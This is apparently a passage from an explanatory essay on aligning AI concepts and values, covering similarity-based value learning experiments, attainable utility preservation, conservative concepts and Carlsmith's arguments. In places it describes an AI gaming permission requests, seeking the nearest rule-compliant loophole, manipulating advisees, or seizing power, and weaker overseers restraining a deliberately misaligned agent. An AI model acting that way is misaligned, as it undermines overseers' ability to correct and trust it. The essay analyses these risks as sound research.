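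The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. People judged how similar the actions were and rated them for ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. A simple program then chose actions and received these ratings as rewards. It generalised from one action to another using a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models, and couldn't form concepts of its own. It had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

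The closer a model's similarities were to people's, the better the program usually did with the new actions. For morality, the correlation between this closeness and the program's average reward was 0.63. Of the ten qualities, only difficulty didn't fit the pattern, perhaps because how difficult an action is varies so much from person to person.

Wynn and colleagues also tried a similarity table based only on the length of each description. When the program learned morality with this table, it chose immoral actions about 438 times in 1,000 turns with new actions, compared with about 18 times when it used people's similarity judgments. But when the researchers rewarded it for choosing long descriptions instead, it made fewer bad choices during training with the length table than with people's judgments. Human-like groupings helped because the program had to learn human values, and other goals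 can favor other groupings.

The experiment doesn't fully separate concepts from values. People may consider stealing a quarter similar to refusing to pay a taxi driver because they think both are dishonest. If so, their similarity judgements already contain some of the values the program had to learn. This would explain why the method works, but it would also mean that designers can't always align concepts first and values afterwards.

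In another experiment, nine language models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose the actions themselves. Most averaged less than one immoral action, so more human-like similarities could improve their performance only slightly. The correlation between similarity and reward was only 0.1.

### Limiting side effects without naming them

It takes a long message to explain "important side effect" to an AI that doesn't share our values. Impact measures try to avoid the phrase by discouraging all large effects. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), the agent has one main goal and a set of auxiliary goals. It doesn't pursue the auxiliary goals, but it loses reward if an action changes how well it could pursue them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*,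 set out the rule, which in words is

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (total change in what it could achieve / total it could achieve after doing nothing)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. The change is measured relative to doing nothing, and gains count as well as losses, so the agent also has a reason not to make itself more powerful.

Suppose a robot has to cross a forest. It can trample through a patch of mushrooms for a reward of 5 or walk around it for a reward of 4. Its auxiliary goals are to collect red mushrooms, to collect brown ones and to reach a gate. If it does nothing, it could score 10 on each, or 30 in total. After trampling the patch, it could score 4, 5 and 10, a total change of 11. After walking around, it could score 10, 9 and 9, a total change of 2. If λ is 5, trampling is worth 5 − 5 × 11/30, or about 3.2, and walking around is worth 4 − 5 × 2/30, or about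 3.7. The robot therefore walks around the patch, although nobody told it that the mushrooms mattered.

The reasoning is that an agent that can still pursue many goals can often still pursue the one its designers should have given it, so they can still correct their mistake. The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble human values. In Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), agents in small grid worlds behaved cautiously and still did their tasks with randomly generated auxiliary goals.

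But the robot's random auxiliary goals can only refer to things in its model. If its model of the forest doesn't include mushrooms, it will trample the patch. Whoever chooses the model has to think of what might matter, or rely on it being obvious from the environment.

The penalty also measures only what the agent can do, so it can miss harm to people. A cancer treatment that leaves a patient permanently sad may have almost no effect on a machine's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. Designers could add a goal about the patient's mood, but then they would be using their own values to choose the goals. They also have to choose λ and a baseline to compare the robot's actions with. If λ were below about 3.3, the robot would trample the mushrooms. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline for a robot in a forest, but a terrible one for a robot that is halfway through operating on a patient.

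Attainable utility preservation therefore seems better at preventing an agent from gaining power or destroying many options than at distinguishing harmless small changes from harmful ones. Overman and Bayati replaced the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and report that weaker overseers could restrain a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on a set of programming tasks. Their method adjusts λ after each bad outcome, so someone still has to specify which outcomes are bad.

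### Acting only on clear cases

A simpler precaution is for an AI to act only on clear examples of a concept and ask people about the rest. Alignment researchers call a concept limited to clear examples a conservative concept. An AI with a conservative concept of a paperclip would make ordinary paperclips but not molecule-sized ones.

An agent's goals determine which cases count as borderline, because how clear a case must be before the agent acts without checking depends on what is at stake. The forager gains 1 from eating a safe mushroom and loses 10 from eating a toxic one, so eating a mushroom with a chance p of being toxic is worth 1 − 11p on average. Suppose she can also ask a botanist, who is always right, for a fee of 0.2. Asking is then worth 0.8 − p on average, because she eats the mushroom only if it is safe. She should eat it without asking if p is below 2%, throw it away if p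 is above 80%, and ask in between. If eating a toxic mushroom would lose her 100 instead of 10, she should eat without asking only if p is below 0.2%.

These calculations also depend on her knowing p. An AI that is 99.9% confident that a frozen brain isn't a person won't ask about it. Telling the AI to ask about anything unlike its training examples wouldn't be enough, because every new case differs from them in some way and the AI would need to know which differences matter. Doing nothing isn't safe either, because the brain would thaw.

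Yudkowsky's objection to asking applies here too, because a powerful AI could exploit borderline cases of "ask", "me" and "say yes". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that this is a real problem but thinks people can overstate it. A concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular AI will actually put on it. An AI that avoids lying while it does something else puts much less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

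This is a good reply if the AI has no strong reason to get a yes. But an AI that is rewarded for completing tasks, and needs permission to complete them, has a reason to find an easy way to get it. Carlsmith acknowledges a similar danger, that an AI whose preferred plan breaks a rule may look for the most similar plan that doesn't.

### Extending concepts as people would

Carlsmith also argues that AIs will often have to apply human concepts to situations nobody has faced before, and that we should want them to do this as we would after careful thought. He calls this human-like philosophy. Philosophers try to state what a concept such as knowledge involves, test their account on unusual cases, and revise the account or their judgements until the two are consistent.

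There may be no single correct way to do this. For example, people deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments could extend their present moral concepts in several directions. They may still want an AI to extend those concepts as they would themselves, even if they can't explain exactly how they would do it. Carlsmith accepts that different people might reach different conclusions even after reflection, so someone would have to choose whose reflection the AI should follow.

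He expects advanced AIs to become capable of human-like philosophy by default, because a superintelligent machine would know how people extend their concepts. Getting the machine to use this ability when it acts is harder. Researchers can check some forecasts by waiting to see what happens, but no experiment will show whether a new moral judgement is right, so it is hard to know when to reward an AI for one.

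In an earlier essay, Carlsmith argues that an AI's concepts don't have to match ours exactly. Image classifiers, for example, make some mistakes that no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses. Carlsmith is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs will have strange motives that lead to disaster. He agrees that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal with enormous power could leave a world with almost nothing of value. But he thinks designers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which leaves more room for error.

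He also points out that language models acquire concepts such as honesty early in their training. Evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care directly about the number of their descendants' genes, because they had no such concept. This makes it more likely that human concepts will end up in an AI's motives, though he admits that an AI could understand them without caring about them. He took some comfort from how well models had behaved in unfamiliar situations at the time he wrote, but thought their motives might still turn out to be very strange.

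People can recognise many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, without subtle philosophy. Carlsmith therefore suggests first building AIs that avoid these, then using their help with harder cases. He makes an exception for manipulation. A superintelligent adviser will influence people in ways they may not understand, so it will have to decide for itself which kinds of influence they would object to. People can't postpone this problem, because they will be relying on such advisers while they work on the others.

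Manipulation is also a problem for the idea of following people's reflection, because what people conclude after careful thought depends partly on who helps them think. An AI might lead them to opposite conclusions about frozen brains by changing the order in which it explained the arguments. Hibbard's AI had a similar flaw, since it could have made people easier to satisfy. The designers would have to say which influences spoil someone's reflection, and their answer would depend on what they value.

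### What the answers assume and where researchers have tested them

De Blanc's approach is most likely to work if the world determines which concepts are good, regardless of the agent's goals, because each new model should then keep most of the groupings that made the old one accurate. In that case, a capable machine would also form most human concepts without special training. Attainable utility preservation would benefit too, since the machine's model would probably include most of what people turn out to care about.

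Sotala's method fits the view that concepts are tools for achieving goals. If that view is right, a machine whose goals differ from ours may not learn our concepts by itself. Designers then have more reason to teach it how people group things, as Rane and Wynn and their colleagues recommend.

The case for having an AI ask people, or extend concepts as they would, is strongest if the boundaries of some concepts depend on what people care about. If the facts alone determined whether a frozen brain is a person, a well-informed AI could work out the answer without consulting anyone. Concept extrapolation also depends on facts about the world, because the AI has to learn from its data which features that usually occur together can occur separately.

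The evidence comes mostly from small or older systems. Researchers have tested attainable utility preservation in grid worlds, de Blanc's translation in one corridor, and joint inference about concepts and rewards in three mazes. The language models in Wynn and colleagues' experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and Armstrong's team began with image classification. Overman and Bayati's 2026 experiments involve more recent kinds of agent, but they test oversight rather than what happens when an agent's concepts change. Carlsmith relies on arguments and the general behaviour of recent language models. In all of these experiments, the researchers either fixed the agent's concepts in advance or chose how they would change.
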